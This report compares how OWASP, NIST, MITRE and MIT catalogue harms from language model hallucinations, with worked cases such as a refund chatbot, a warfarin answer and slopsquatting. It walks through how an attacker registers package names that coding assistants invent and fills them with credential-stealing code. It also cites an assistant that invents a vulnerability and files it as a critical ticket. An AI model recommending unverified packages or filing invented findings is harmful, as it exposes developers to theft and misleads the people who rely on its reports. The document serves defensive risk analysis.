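# Threat taxonomies for harms from hallucinations in language model systems

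## When is a false model output a security problem?

A language model is a program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Some of that text is false, though it usually reads as smoothly as the true text. Researchers and engineers call this false output a hallucination. Companies now connect language models to customer service desks, programming tools and automated workflows, so a hallucination can cost a customer money or put hostile code on a company's network.

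A threat taxonomy sorts possible harms or attacks into defined classes so that people can analyse them consistently. Several organisations publish taxonomies relevant to false output, including the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation for software security; MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation; and NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They use different terms for overlapping concepts, so the terms need defining first.

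### Terms

Here, hallucination means model output that presents something false or unsupported as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines it more narrowly as a plausible falsehood. The paper also repeats a distinction from older research between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. For example, a model that miscounts the letters in a word the user typed has produced an intrinsic hallucination.

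The generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) uses the term "confabulation" instead of "hallucination", noting the complaint that the latter attributes human characteristics to a machine. Some researchers use "confabulation" more narrowly. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* applies it to answers that a model gives without sufficient knowledge and that are arbitrary or incompatible across runs. This distinction matters for security because an attacker can prepare for a false output only if it recurs.

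*LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, an entry in OWASP's 2025 risk list, defines misinformation as false or misleading model output that appears credible. This category is broader than hallucination, which is a major cause of misinformation alongside biased or incomplete training data. Disinformation is false content that someone spreads to deceive, so the same sentence can be misinformation or disinformation depending on the intent of the people behind it. Overreliance is a recipient's failure to check model output as carefully as the stakes require before acting on it.

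The terms threat, vulnerability, risk and harm come from general risk analysis, but everyday speech often treats them as interchangeable. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, an information systems manual that predates today's large language models, defines a threat as a circumstance or event that could damage an organisation or other people through an information system. A vulnerability is a weakness that a source of threats could exploit. Harm is the damage, and risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its size. If a shop's chatbot misquotes a refund rule, the misquotation is the threatening event, the missing check against the written policy is the vulnerability, and the customer's lost money is the harm. The risk depends on how often this happens and how much it costs. OWASP uses "vulnerability" more loosely, applying it to misinformation itself, whereas under NIST's definition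 the vulnerability is the weakness that lets the false output through.

NIST's manual leaves it somewhat open whether a false output is a security problem. It counts human errors, equipment failures and accidents as sources of threats, alongside hostile attacks, so a security event does not require an attacker. But it ties information security risk to the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a chatbot can misstate a rule without leaking secrets, improperly changing data or stopping a service.

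### Why models produce fluent falsehoods

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed current explanation of hallucinations. One part covers the initial training on large amounts of text (pretraining), and the other covers the tests developers later use to judge their models.

For pretraining, the argument compares generating text with an easier task, sorting given statements into valid and erroneous. Any language model can do this sorting in a crude way: count a statement as valid if the model assigns it more than a certain probability. A model that sorts badly must then also generate errors, at a rate that satisfies

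error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's total probability for statements above the cut-off differs from their total probability in the training text. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small. That leaves the difficulty of sorting valid statements from erroneous ones. A model can learn the patterns of grammar, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that never saw the date cannot tell it from the wrong ones.

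In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Country capitals appear many times, and models seldom get them wrong. Most book and article references also appear many times, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may be because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The same reasoning plausibly extends to software package names, which are also exact strings that a registry stores and a model only approximates.

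Later training reduces these errors but does not remove them, and the second part of the explanation is that most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by answering and zero by abstaining, so answering is the better strategy whenever it has any chance of being right. If tests deducted L points for a wrong answer, answering would raise its average score only when the chance of being right exceeded L/(1+L), which is 75% for a penalty of three points. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in 2025, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit.

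The 2026 paper also reports an experiment in which four leading models of late 2025 answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. With this rule, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, while scores that subtract a point per error imply that its wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%. The safer version would therefore rank lower on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

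This is good evidence about the incentive but weaker evidence about how much of the problem it causes, because the experiment shows which version would score better and doesn't track which one developers choose. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to another contributing cause, the human ratings that developers use in later training: raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and the model learns that preference.

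Whether hallucination is inevitable depends partly on what counts as one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can give the correct answer for every input. The proof counts any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. Both can be true if the proof counts an abstention as a mismatch and OpenAI treats it as acceptable behaviour. Abstention matters most to a security team because an answer of "I don't know" doesn't give users a false rule to follow or a false package name to install.

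Models differ widely in how often they abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented microbe names and told them they could reply "NA" for an unknown species. About a third of the responses classified the non-existent organism anyway, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 92%. These figures can't be assumed to hold for package names or legal cases, but they suggest that the choice of model can greatly change the exposure.

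### From error to harm

A false output does no damage by itself. The path from error to harm has four steps:

1. The model produces a falsehood.
2. A person or a program accepts it.
3. An action follows.
4. Someone suffers harm.

NIST describes a similar sequence for human readers, who believe false content, often because of its confident tone, and then act on it or pass it on. In a program, the equivalent of belief is code that passes an output to the next operation without checking it. The Japanese technology site TechFeed, reporting on OWASP's 2026 list, mentions incidents in which erroneous output triggered automated business workflows and improper calls to other software.

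An attacker can enter this path in more than one place. They can cause the falsehood at the first step, for instance by corrupting training data or planting text in a document that the model will read. They can also leave the model alone, learn which falsehoods it tends to produce, and prepare something for whoever accepts one, such as a convincing web page or a malicious download. The victim's own action at the third step then sets off the attack.

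A false output can also lead to harm without an attacker. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a company offers an inaccurate chatbot for medical diagnosis, patients are harmed, and the company loses a lawsuit. Two hypothetical cases make the contrast clearer.

In the first example, a clothing shop accepts returns within 14 days, but its support chatbot tells a customer that she has 30 days to return a coat. She brings it back on day 20, and the staff refuse it. Either she bears the cost of the coat or the shop does, perhaps after a legal dispute like the one Air Canada lost over its chatbot.

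In the second case, a developer asks a coding assistant for a library that reads bank statements. The assistant recommends a package whose name resembles those of real libraries but which did not exist when the model's training ended. An attacker had asked the assistant similar questions, noticed the name in its answers, and registered it in a public repository with code that copies passwords. When the developer installs the package, the code sends the passwords to the attacker. Checking only whether the package exists would not have prevented this, because by then it did. The recommendation is still false because it suggests that the package is a genuine library for the job.

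### Five questions for comparing catalogues

Both cases begin with a model stating something without adequate grounds. This shared cause and the points where the cases later differ give five questions to ask about any catalogue.

1. *What caused the falsehood?* In both cases it was the model's own guess. It could as easily have been an outdated policy page that the chatbot consulted, or text that an attacker planted. The remedies differ: a better model does not correct an old policy page.

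2. *Does anyone exploit it?* Nobody exploits the refund error, although a customer who discovered it and made a habit of late returns would be doing so. The package attacker exploits an error without having caused it. Cause and exploitation therefore need separate answers, and a catalogue that recognises only attacks on the model will miss this one.

3. *What kind of content is false?* The chatbot misstates a rule, and the assistant supplies an invented reference, a name for something that does not exist. An outsider can register a name and decide what it leads to. No outsider can register a refund rule.

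4. *Who or what relies on it?* A customer relies on the chatbot and a developer on the assistant. If the assistant could install packages by itself, a program would take the developer's place, and the pause in which a person might have looked up the name would disappear.

5. *What harm results?* The refund error leads to a financial loss and possibly legal liability. The package leads to stolen credentials, a loss of confidentiality in the strict sense of NIST's manual, and possibly to further intrusions.

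The package case is a security problem under any ordinary definition, since it has an attacker, a weakness and a breach. The refund case qualifies only if the definition includes both accidents and harms beyond confidentiality, integrity and availability. Security teams may still be the right people to handle the refund case, because checking output before anyone acts on it would have prevented the harm, and they would want the same check for the package case.

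### Three kinds of catalogue

Catalogues also differ in purpose, which explains some of their apparent disagreements. A ranked risk list helps a team decide where to look first. The best-known example is OWASP's Top 10 for language model applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) dates the third version to August 4, 2026, and says it is meant to help practitioners set priorities. Misinformation ranks seventh, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The ranks reflect judgements of priority rather than measured frequency. Prompt injection, the use of crafted input to change a model's behaviour, ranks first despite relatively few recorded incidents.

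An attack technique matrix classifies threats by what the attacker does. MITRE ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems, groups numbered techniques under the goals they serve. The matrix suits the package case well because an analyst can trace the attacker's steps from learning the invented name to stealing the passwords. It has no natural place for the refund case, which has no attacker.

A broad risk register lists many kinds of harm, malicious or not, without ranking them or tracing an attack. NIST's generative AI profile is a register of twelve risks. The refund error fits under confabulation, but the package case falls under four of the risks. The invented name is confabulation, the developer's trust in it is "Human-AI Configuration", the unvetted component is "Value Chain and Component Integration", and the theft is "Information Security". NIST also offers an optional grouping that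 puts confabulation under malfunction and information security under misuse, so a team that divided its work this way could assign one incident to two groups.

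## How do the OWASP lists for language model applications define the risk?

### How OWASP makes the list

OWASP is best known for its Top 10 list of security risks in web applications. Its lists have no legal force because it is neither a regulator nor a standards body. But auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents (language model systems that choose and carry out steps using tools). A software supplier may therefore have to show customers how it handles each risk on the list, so the wording of an entry can affect what the supplier has to show.

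The OWASP Top 10 for large language model (LLM) applications began in spring 2023. In O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, the project's founder, Steve Wilson, recalls collecting research papers and blog posts on language model security and summarising them with ChatGPT. He then showed ChatGPT some entries from OWASP's web list, asked it to draft a similar list for language models, and sent the result to Jeff Williams, one of OWASP's founders.

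Hundreds of practitioners now contribute to the list and largely set its order by vote. Wilson told the software security company ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the first list came out. The 2023 and 2025 editions relied on the vote alone. The 2026 edition also uses a record of actual incidents, which counts for a quarter of the result.

### From overreliance to misinformation

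OWASP has changed the name of its entry on false output once and its definition several times.

| Edition | Date | Entry | Core of the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (draft) | May 2023 | LLM09: Overreliance | Overreliance can lead to misinformation or inappropriate content |
| 1.0 | August 2023 | LLM09: Overreliance | People or systems depend on a model without enough oversight |
| 1.1 | October 2023 | LLM09: Overreliance | People or systems that depend too much on a model may face misinformation and other harms |
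| 2025 | November 2024 | LLM09:2025 Misinformation | A model produces false or misleading information that appears credible |
| 2026 | August 2026 | LLM07:2026 Misinformation | A model's output is incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading, and credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action |

Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* gives the dates of the draft, version 1.1 and the 2025 edition. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM (Large Language Model) applications is out!* (Paganini, 2023) reported the release of version 1.0 on August 3, 2023. OWASP (2026) dates the newest edition to August 3, 2026, while Infosecurity Magazine dates it to August 4.

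In the draft, OWASP (2023) treated misinformation as a result of overreliance. That causal order makes sense for a newsroom that publishes whatever a model writes, since the newsroom spreads the falsehood by relying on the model. It makes less sense for a customer reading a chatbot's answer, because the answer contains the false statement before she relies on it.

A copy of the version 1.0 entry, *LLM09*, still begins with people or systems that depend on a model without sufficient oversight, and OWASP (2023) kept this emphasis in the short summary for version 1.1. The archived web page for the entry, OWASP's *LLM09*, begins instead with a model that produces erroneous information and presents it authoritatively. Harm follows when people or systems trust the information without confirming it. The page has no version number, but its title is still "Overreliance", so OWASP had begun to shift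 the definition towards the model's output before it changed the name.

The 2025 edition completed the shift by naming misinformation as the risk and treating overreliance as a related issue that makes its impact worse. The new name changes who appears to be at fault. In the refund case, it would be odd to call the customer overreliant, because she asked the shop and the shop's own system answered. "Misinformation" puts the fault in the answer. The older name is still useful, because a company usually has more control over how it uses a model than over how often the model errs. One example of the vulnerability on the archived page is a system whose designers included no checks to handle wrong answers, which describes the shop better than the customer.

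Commentators disagree about what the 2025 edition emphasised. Respan describes the new name as a move from user behaviour to the output itself. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from a company that makes application security tools, describes the 2025 entry as mostly concerned with users who trust fluent output too much. The text supports both readings, because it defines the risk by the output but explains the harm almost entirely through users who fail to check it. The 2023 definitions mentioned "systems or people", but the 2025 definition of overreliance mentions only users. By including automated workflows, the 2026 definition therefore partly returns to something OWASP recognised in 2023, though it describes them in far more detail.

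### What the 2025 entry covers

The 2025 entry lists four kinds of risk, each with a real example.

- *Factual inaccuracies* are incorrect statements that lead users to make bad decisions. OWASP's example is Air Canada's chatbot, which misinformed travellers.
- *Unsupported claims* are assertions without any basis, which OWASP considers especially harmful in healthcare and legal proceedings. Its example is the fake court cases that ChatGPT invented and that caused trouble in a real court.
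- *Misrepresentation of expertise* occurs when a model gives the illusion of understanding a complex topic. In OWASP's example, chatbots suggested uncertainty about health questions where there was none, so users believed that unsupported treatments were still under debate.
- *Unsafe code generation* covers suggestions of code libraries that are insecure or do not exist.

The four kinds overlap. An invented court case is both factually inaccurate and unsupported, so a team that used these kinds to count its own incidents would need a rule for such cases. The name "misrepresentation of expertise" is also a little misleading, because it suggests a model that claims to know too much, while the model in the example expresses unwarranted doubt. Training a model to hedge more often could make this error more common.

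Unsafe code generation combines two problems that call for different checks. The generated code may use an insecure library, whose flaws a developer can look up if they are on public record. It may also use a library that does not exist, which has no record to check and becomes dangerous only when someone registers its name.

The 2025 version then gives two scenarios. The one with an attacker closely resembles the case of the invented bank-statement library. Attackers look for package names that popular coding assistants often invent and publish malicious packages under them. The archived Overreliance page already had a shorter version, in which a model suggests a non-existent package and a trusting developer integrates a malicious one, but it didn't explain how the malicious package came to exist.

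In the scenario without an attacker, a company's inaccurate medical chatbot harms patients. OWASP lists it under "Example Attack Scenarios" but stresses that the breakdown needs no malicious attacker. OWASP blames insufficient oversight and reliability, so the company's decision to offer the chatbot is part of the cause. The scenario ends with the reputational and financial damage to the company, although the patients were harmed first. NIST's definition of a threat covers harm to both, so a team that borrows the scenario should record both harms.

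OWASP recommends eight mitigations, which act at different points on the path from error to harm. Two are meant to reduce the number of falsehoods the model produces. Retrieval-augmented generation fetches relevant passages from a trusted database and gives them to the model along with the question. Fine-tuning trains the model further on selected material. OWASP also lists chain-of-thought prompting under fine-tuning, although it changes only the instructions, by asking the model to write out intermediate reasoning.

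Five mitigations try to stop people or programs from accepting a falsehood:

- checking output against trusted sources, with human oversight for critical information
- validating key outputs automatically
- telling users about the risks and limits
- designing interfaces that label AI-generated content and state what the system is for
- training users to verify what they read

The remaining one, secure coding practices, keeps bad suggestions out of finished software.

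OWASP gives no figures for how much these measures help, but the scenarios show some of their limits. Four of the five measures against acceptance depend largely on people paying attention, and patients often consult a medical chatbot because they cannot judge the answer themselves. Retrieval can also fail in the package scenario if the trusted database is the public package registry, which will contain the attacker's package and appear to confirm the recommendation. A list of company-approved packages would be a safer source.

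None of the eight precautions limits the damage once someone has acted on a false output. For example, a developer who installs the wrong package loses much less if the machine has no stored passwords, but other entries on the list cover that kind of precaution.

The 2025 edition omits two of the older remedies. One was to compare several answers to the same prompt and filter out inconsistent ones. This can catch arbitrary errors, as in the two-answer experiment by Kalai and colleagues, but it is unreliable against invented package names, because the names most useful to an attacker are those that models repeat. The other was to divide a complex task among several agents so that each would be accountable for a smaller part. By 2026 OWASP had become more concerned about what happens when one agent acts on another's mistake.

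### What changed in 2026

Misinformation moved from ninth place to seventh in the 2026 edition, so its identifier is LLM07:2026. SC Media, which produced its report in partnership with the OWASP project, lists it seventh, as do Invicti and Respan. A table in Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* lists it as LLM08, and TechFeed repeats that number, but the table is unreliable because it puts output handling sixth while the article's text puts it tenth.

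OWASP changes the numbering between editions, so readers can mistake one risk for another when an identifier is cited without its year. LLM07 meant System Prompt Leakage in the 2025 edition, and LLM09, the old number for Misinformation, now means Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, which covers flaws in the search technology that selects documents for a model.

Infosecurity Magazine and Respan report the new definition in almost the same words, which suggests that both follow OWASP's text closely. The 2025 definition covered false or misleading output, and the new one adds incomplete and unsupported output. A chatbot that correctly says a shop accepts returns within 14 days, but omits that sale items are excluded, could now meet the definition.

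The definition also requires the output to be credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. This is a more practical test than "appears credible", but it stretches the word when applied to software. A program accepts whatever passes its checks, so a well-formed date or account number may count as "credible" even if a person would find it absurd.

The reported causes again include hallucinations and biased data, along with ambiguous prompts. For example, a customer who asks a shop's chatbot "How long do I have?" may get the correct time limit for exchanges when she wanted the one for refunds. To help her, the chatbot would need to ask which limit she meant, because its facts are already correct.

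Invicti gives an example of how a false output can spread before anyone checks it, or how "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action", in the words it quotes from OWASP's document. A company asks a coding assistant to review its software and file a report on anything that looks broken. The assistant invents a vulnerability and files a ticket marked critical before anyone has checked the claim. An engineer then spends three hours investigating a flaw that does not exist.

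The recommended mitigations follow the same shift from belief to action. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from the security testing company Citadelo, names two. "Ground Claims Before Action" requires authoritative and current sources for an output before anything acts on it. The "Claim-Check-Act Pattern" puts a verification step between generating a claim and carrying out an action.

A shop that let its chatbot approve refunds could apply the pattern like this:

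1. The model claims that the customer's coat qualifies for a refund under a 30-day rule.
2. A separate program looks up the purchase date and the written policy, and finds a 14-day limit.
3. The program refuses the refund, or passes the case to an employee.

The model can still be wrong at the first step, but its error no longer moves money. The error could still mislead the customer unless the program checks the claim before the chatbot states it.

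Infosecurity Magazine describes the recommendation slightly differently, saying that the model itself should verify claims before acting. The separate program is safer for the shop because it reads the refund rule from the policy, whereas a model that gets the rule wrong may get it wrong again when asked to check.

### One malicious package, four entries

SC Media reports that the 2026 edition stresses how far AI security risks overlap. For example, four OWASP entries apply to the bank-statement library case, though two of them depend on how the developer uses the assistant.

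Misinformation applies because the recommendation is false, whether or not an attacker registers the name. If nobody registers it, the installation fails and the developer loses a few minutes.

Supply Chain covers the components that a company takes from others, including ordinary software packages, models, training data and add-ons to models. It applies once the attacker has published the package. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2026), from a company that teaches security testing, reports that the 2026 edition describes this attack under Supply Chain and calls it slopsquatting. Slopsquatting means registering a software package under a name that models invent, so that people or agents install it. Respan and SC Media focus on models and data in their accounts of the entry and don't mention the attack, so the specific placement rests on HackerDNA. Even without that report, the attack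 fits the general category because the developer has brought in a hostile component from outside.

Respan stresses integrity checks, digital signatures and file hashes in its summary of Supply Chain. A file hash is a short fingerprint that reveals whether anyone has altered a file. These measures work well when an attacker replaces a genuine file, but here the attacker is the publisher. The package's fingerprint matches the one its publisher intended, so the developer also needs a reason to trust the publisher.

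Excessive Agency applies only if the assistant can do more than recommend. OWASP divides its causes into excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. An assistant could have excessive functionality if it can run any command when its job requires only editing files, excessive permissions if its account has access to stored passwords it never needs, and excessive autonomy if it can install packages without asking anyone. If the developer reads the recommendation and types the installation command herself, the model has taken no action and the entry doesn't apply.

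According to Respan, Excessive Agency applies regardless of what caused the model to misbehave, which makes it a useful complement to Misinformation. An assistant without access to passwords cannot expose them by installing a malicious package, whether it invented the package's name or read it in a document where an attacker had planted it.

Improper Output Handling concerns software that passes a model's output to another component without enough validation. A typical case is a web page that displays the output directly, so that a visitor's browser runs any hostile code in it. According to Respan, OWASP classifies wrong output as Misinformation and unsafe use of output as Improper Output Handling. The two can occur separately, as when a chatbot displays a false refund rule in safe text, or when a correct answer breaks a page that handles it unsafely.

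In the package case, both problems can occur together. If a program takes the package name from the assistant's answer and sends it straight to an installer, the output is wrong and the program uses it unsafely. The usual remedy for hostile characters will not help because the name contains none and its format is valid. Only a check on what the name refers to would stop the installation.

Respan adds that the 2026 edition includes insecure code from assistants under Improper Output Handling. Together with HackerDNA's account of slopsquatting, this suggests that both parts of the 2025 category of unsafe code generation are now also covered outside Misinformation. OWASP widened existing entries rather than adding new ones, reasoning that narrow categories would fragment the list. As a result, a reader who looks only under Misinformation may miss advice about slopsquatting.

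If a company's incident records allow only one label, Supply Chain is probably the best choice after a theft, because the attacker's package did the damage. But the record should also mention that the assistant invented the package name, because removing the package and blocking its publisher would end this attack without preventing the assistant from recommending another non-existent package.

### The 2026 mapping appendix

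The 2025 edition put links to related frameworks in each entry. Invicti reports that the 2026 edition replaces them with a single appendix, which maps all ten risks to nine other frameworks:

| Framework | What it provides |
|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques for attacking AI systems |
| MITRE ATT&CK | Techniques for attacking computer systems generally |
| MITRE CWE | Types of software and hardware weakness |
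| NIST AI 600-1 | The generative AI profile, with its twelve risks |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | A general process for managing AI risk |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Risks of AI agents |
| OWASP GenAI Data Security | Risks to data in generative AI systems and ways to manage them |
| CSA AI Controls Matrix | Safeguards for AI systems, from the Cloud Security Alliance |
| OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System | A method for scoring the severity of vulnerabilities |

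SC Media also counts nine. Cyber Security News lists eight, leaving out the scoring system.

The appendix specifies which version of each framework it uses. This is useful because OWASP has renumbered its list. "LLM09" covers false output in the 2025 list but document search in the 2026 list, so a company that linked its safeguards to that number in 2025 would find them matched to the wrong risk in 2026. Specifying the version lets readers see which edition a match refers to, but someone still has to update the matches when a framework changes.

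Categories matched in the appendix are not necessarily equivalent, because the nine frameworks serve different purposes. For example, a controls matrix helps a company choose safeguards, while a scoring system helps it judge a risk's severity rather than identify its type.

In September 2026, OWASP (2026) also announced a separate, open resource for such comparisons, the GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk. A crosswalk is a table that matches the categories of one catalogue to those of another. This one connects OWASP's wider guidance on generative AI, not just the Top 10, to established security, risk and compliance frameworks.

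## How do government and research catalogues classify false output?

### Confabulation in the NIST profile

The appendix to OWASP's 2026 list maps its risks to NIST AI 600-1, the generative AI profile that NIST published in July 2024. A NIST profile applies the general AI Risk Management Framework to one setting or technology, in this case models that generate text, images or other content. NIST AI 600-1 is voluntary and covers all industries. It includes only risks for which some evidence already existed, and confabulation is the second of the twelve risks it lists.

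NIST defines confabulation as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. Its longer description also includes output that contradicts an earlier statement in the same context or departs from the prompt or other input. For example, a doctor might ask for a summary of a patient's records and get one that mentions a penicillin allergy found nowhere in them. This is a confabulation even if the patient has the allergy, because the records don't support the statement.

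NIST's description of confabulation also covers the reasons a model gives for an answer. A model can write out logical steps that seem to support a wrong conclusion, or cite a source that does not exist, and either may persuade a reader to trust the answer. NIST's concern here is that misplaced trust, and its description doesn't mention that an outsider could register a name the model invented and exploit it. NIST's final example is a model that falsely claims to be human.

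OWASP's 2026 definition includes omissions, which are harder to classify. A chatbot that leaves out a shop's exception for sale items hasn't said anything false or contradicted anything, so NIST's wording probably excludes this case.

NIST expects confabulation to be a particular problem in long answers to open-ended questions and in fields that require expertise. It treats false statements mainly as a problem of text, since people who generate images, audio or video often want to depict something that never happened. It does not estimate the total harm, which it considers difficult to measure because the effects vary so much.

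NIST reports in a footnote the objection that "hallucination" is a humanlike term. The objection is substantive because the profile lists inappropriate anthropomorphism as a separate risk. The replacement, "confabulation", is also imperfect because it too describes a human condition, though a less familiar one. Psychiatrists use it for false memories that a patient sincerely believes.

### Where confabulation ends and other risks begin

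NIST names some risks after their source and others after the outcome or the thing at risk, so one incident can fall under several of them. A medical example shows how the main risks close to confabulation differ. A patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a hospital's chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache. The chatbot tells her the combination is safe, but taking both drugs raises the risk of serious bleeding, and she ends up in hospital.

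NIST classifies a false answer as confabulation and a user's decision to trust it as part of Human-AI Configuration, the risk category for how people and AI systems interact. This category includes automation bias, or excessive deference to automated systems, which NIST notes can make confabulation worse. It also includes the opposite error, in which experts avoid a system that would have helped them.

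Information Integrity concerns how people create, exchange and consume information across society. The chatbot's answer would raise this risk if many patients received it or passed it on. NIST includes both deliberate disinformation and unintentional misinformation in this category, especially when the misinformation stems from confabulations. One of its examples is a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon. The image spread widely online and caused a brief fall in the stock market.

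Information Security would apply if an attacker had caused the answer. NIST gives two main routes for such an attack, corrupted training data ("data poisoning") and prompt injection. The hospital could not tell from the answer alone which risk applied, because the patient would read the same sentence with or without an attack.

Value Chain and Component Integration covers datasets, models and software libraries from outside suppliers. It would apply if the hospital had bought its chatbot without examining how the supplier tested it. NIST warns that the tests can also contain unnoticed errors, because commonly used test datasets can have wrong labels.

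The invented bank-statement library fits the names of these last two risks better than their definitions, which cover it only if read generously. The definition of Information Security is mostly about AI that makes attacks easier and attacks on AI systems, but this attacker can write ordinary malicious code and leave the model alone. Value Chain is mainly about the components of generative AI systems, while the developer adds the library to her own program.

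NIST also links each risk to the characteristics of trustworthy AI that it threatens. For confabulation, these are safety, validity and reliability, explainability, and fairness. NIST does not list "Secure and Resilient" for confabulation, Information Integrity or Human-AI Configuration, but does list it for Information Security and Value Chain. Under this scheme, a false answer is a failure of reliability and perhaps of safety, and it becomes a security problem only when a risk linked to "Secure and Resilient" is also present.

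The profile's optional grouping is less convincing. It puts Human-AI Configuration under "misuse by humans", which it also calls "malicious use", but the patient with the headache came to harm without misusing anything.

### What NIST suggests doing

Most of the profile consists of suggested actions, each with an identifier and tags for the risks it addresses. The first two letters of the identifier show which of the framework's four functions the action serves: Govern (GV), Map (MP), Measure (MS) or Manage (MG). Three actions are especially relevant to false output.

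| Action | What NIST suggests | Risks tagged |
|---|---|---|
| MS-2.5-003 | Verify the sources and citations in a system's output, before release and during use | Confabulation |
| MP-2.3-003 | Use fact-checking techniques on generated information, especially if it comes from several sources or unknown ones | Information Integrity |
| MS-2.6-004 | Review generated code for risks from unreliable decisions further along | Value Chain and Component Integration; Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content |

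A law firm could carry out the first action by looking up 200 citations from its research assistant's answers each month. NIST does not set a pass mark, but a separate action, GV-1.3-002, recommends that organisations set minimum performance thresholds and use them to decide whether to release a system. The firm would therefore have to decide for itself whether two invented cases in 200 were too many.

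The tags are a poor guide to which actions a team needs. Fact-checking is an obvious response to confabulation, but the action that recommends it, MP-2.3-003, is tagged only for Information Integrity, as is the action that recommends comparing output with known facts. Threat modelling, which means working out in advance what could go wrong with a system, is tagged for Information Security and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A team that searched the profile for "Confabulation" would find the check on citations but miss all of these actions and the review of generated code.

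NIST doesn't explain individual tags, but the fact-checking actions may have received the Information Integrity tag because they were grouped with actions on content provenance (records of where content came from and who changed it), which usually carry that tag. The working group that informed the profile concentrated on provenance, along with governance, testing before release, and disclosure of incidents.

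### Has NIST revised the profile?

NIST appears not to have revised the profile since July 2024. In December 2025, the profile's publication record showed a creation date of July 26, 2024 and no revisions. In June 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed the July 2024 release and no later version. According to that page, NIST was revising the parent framework and had released a concept note in April 2026 for another profile, on critical infrastructure.

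In the existing profile, the identifier MS-2.5-003 means the third suggested action under the framework's subcategory Measure 2.5. If a revised framework renumbers the subcategories, old references could no longer identify the right action, as can happen with OWASP's list.

The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST has accordingly retitled its general page on AI, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*, though the page still links to the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. In these documents the phrase covers ordinary chatbots as well as hypothetical future systems.

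NIST's newer work on incidents again separates malfunction from attack. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a NIST bulletin of November 2, announces a report on a workshop with more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a Part A of its incident guidance for cybersecurity incidents and a possible Part B for the other kinds, because a technically secure system can still cause harm through incorrect output.

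If NIST adopts this division, the warfarin answer will belong in Part B. The package theft will probably fall under both parts, one for the hostile code and one for the assistant's recommendation.

### The MIT repository's two schemes

NIST notes that risks vary by source and by the stage of a system's life at which they arise, but it does not label its twelve risks this way. The AI Risk Repository, a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), does. *The AI risk repository* (2026) describes the project as a response to inconsistent terminology, because people who discuss AI risks use the same word for different problems and different words for the same one. The repository collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks and sorts them in two ways. The total reflects how often published frameworks describe risks, not how often harm occurs.

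The first scheme, the Causal Taxonomy, asks how, when and why a risk occurs. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* gives the definitions:

- *Entity* is AI if the risk results from a decision or action by an AI system, and human if it results from one by people.
- *Intent* is intentional if the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it was unexpected.
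- *Timing* is pre-deployment or post-deployment, depending on whether the risk occurs before or after the system goes into use.

Each of the three also has an "other" option for unclear cases.

The second scheme, the Domain Taxonomy, has 24 subdomains grouped into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, includes the MIT schemes among its taxonomies but describes 23 specific domains, so anyone combining data from the two would need to check which version each used.

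The warfarin answer is most naturally classified as AI, unintentional and post-deployment, in subdomain 3.1, "False or misleading information". That subdomain covers systems that inadvertently generate incorrect information, and its definition mentions physical harm to people who make decisions based on false beliefs. But the classification changes if the analyst classifies a different part of the incident.

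| Part of the incident | Entity | Intent | Timing | Closest subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gives a wrong answer | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment | 3.1 False or misleading information |
| The patient follows it without asking a pharmacist | Human | Unintentional | Post-deployment | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use |
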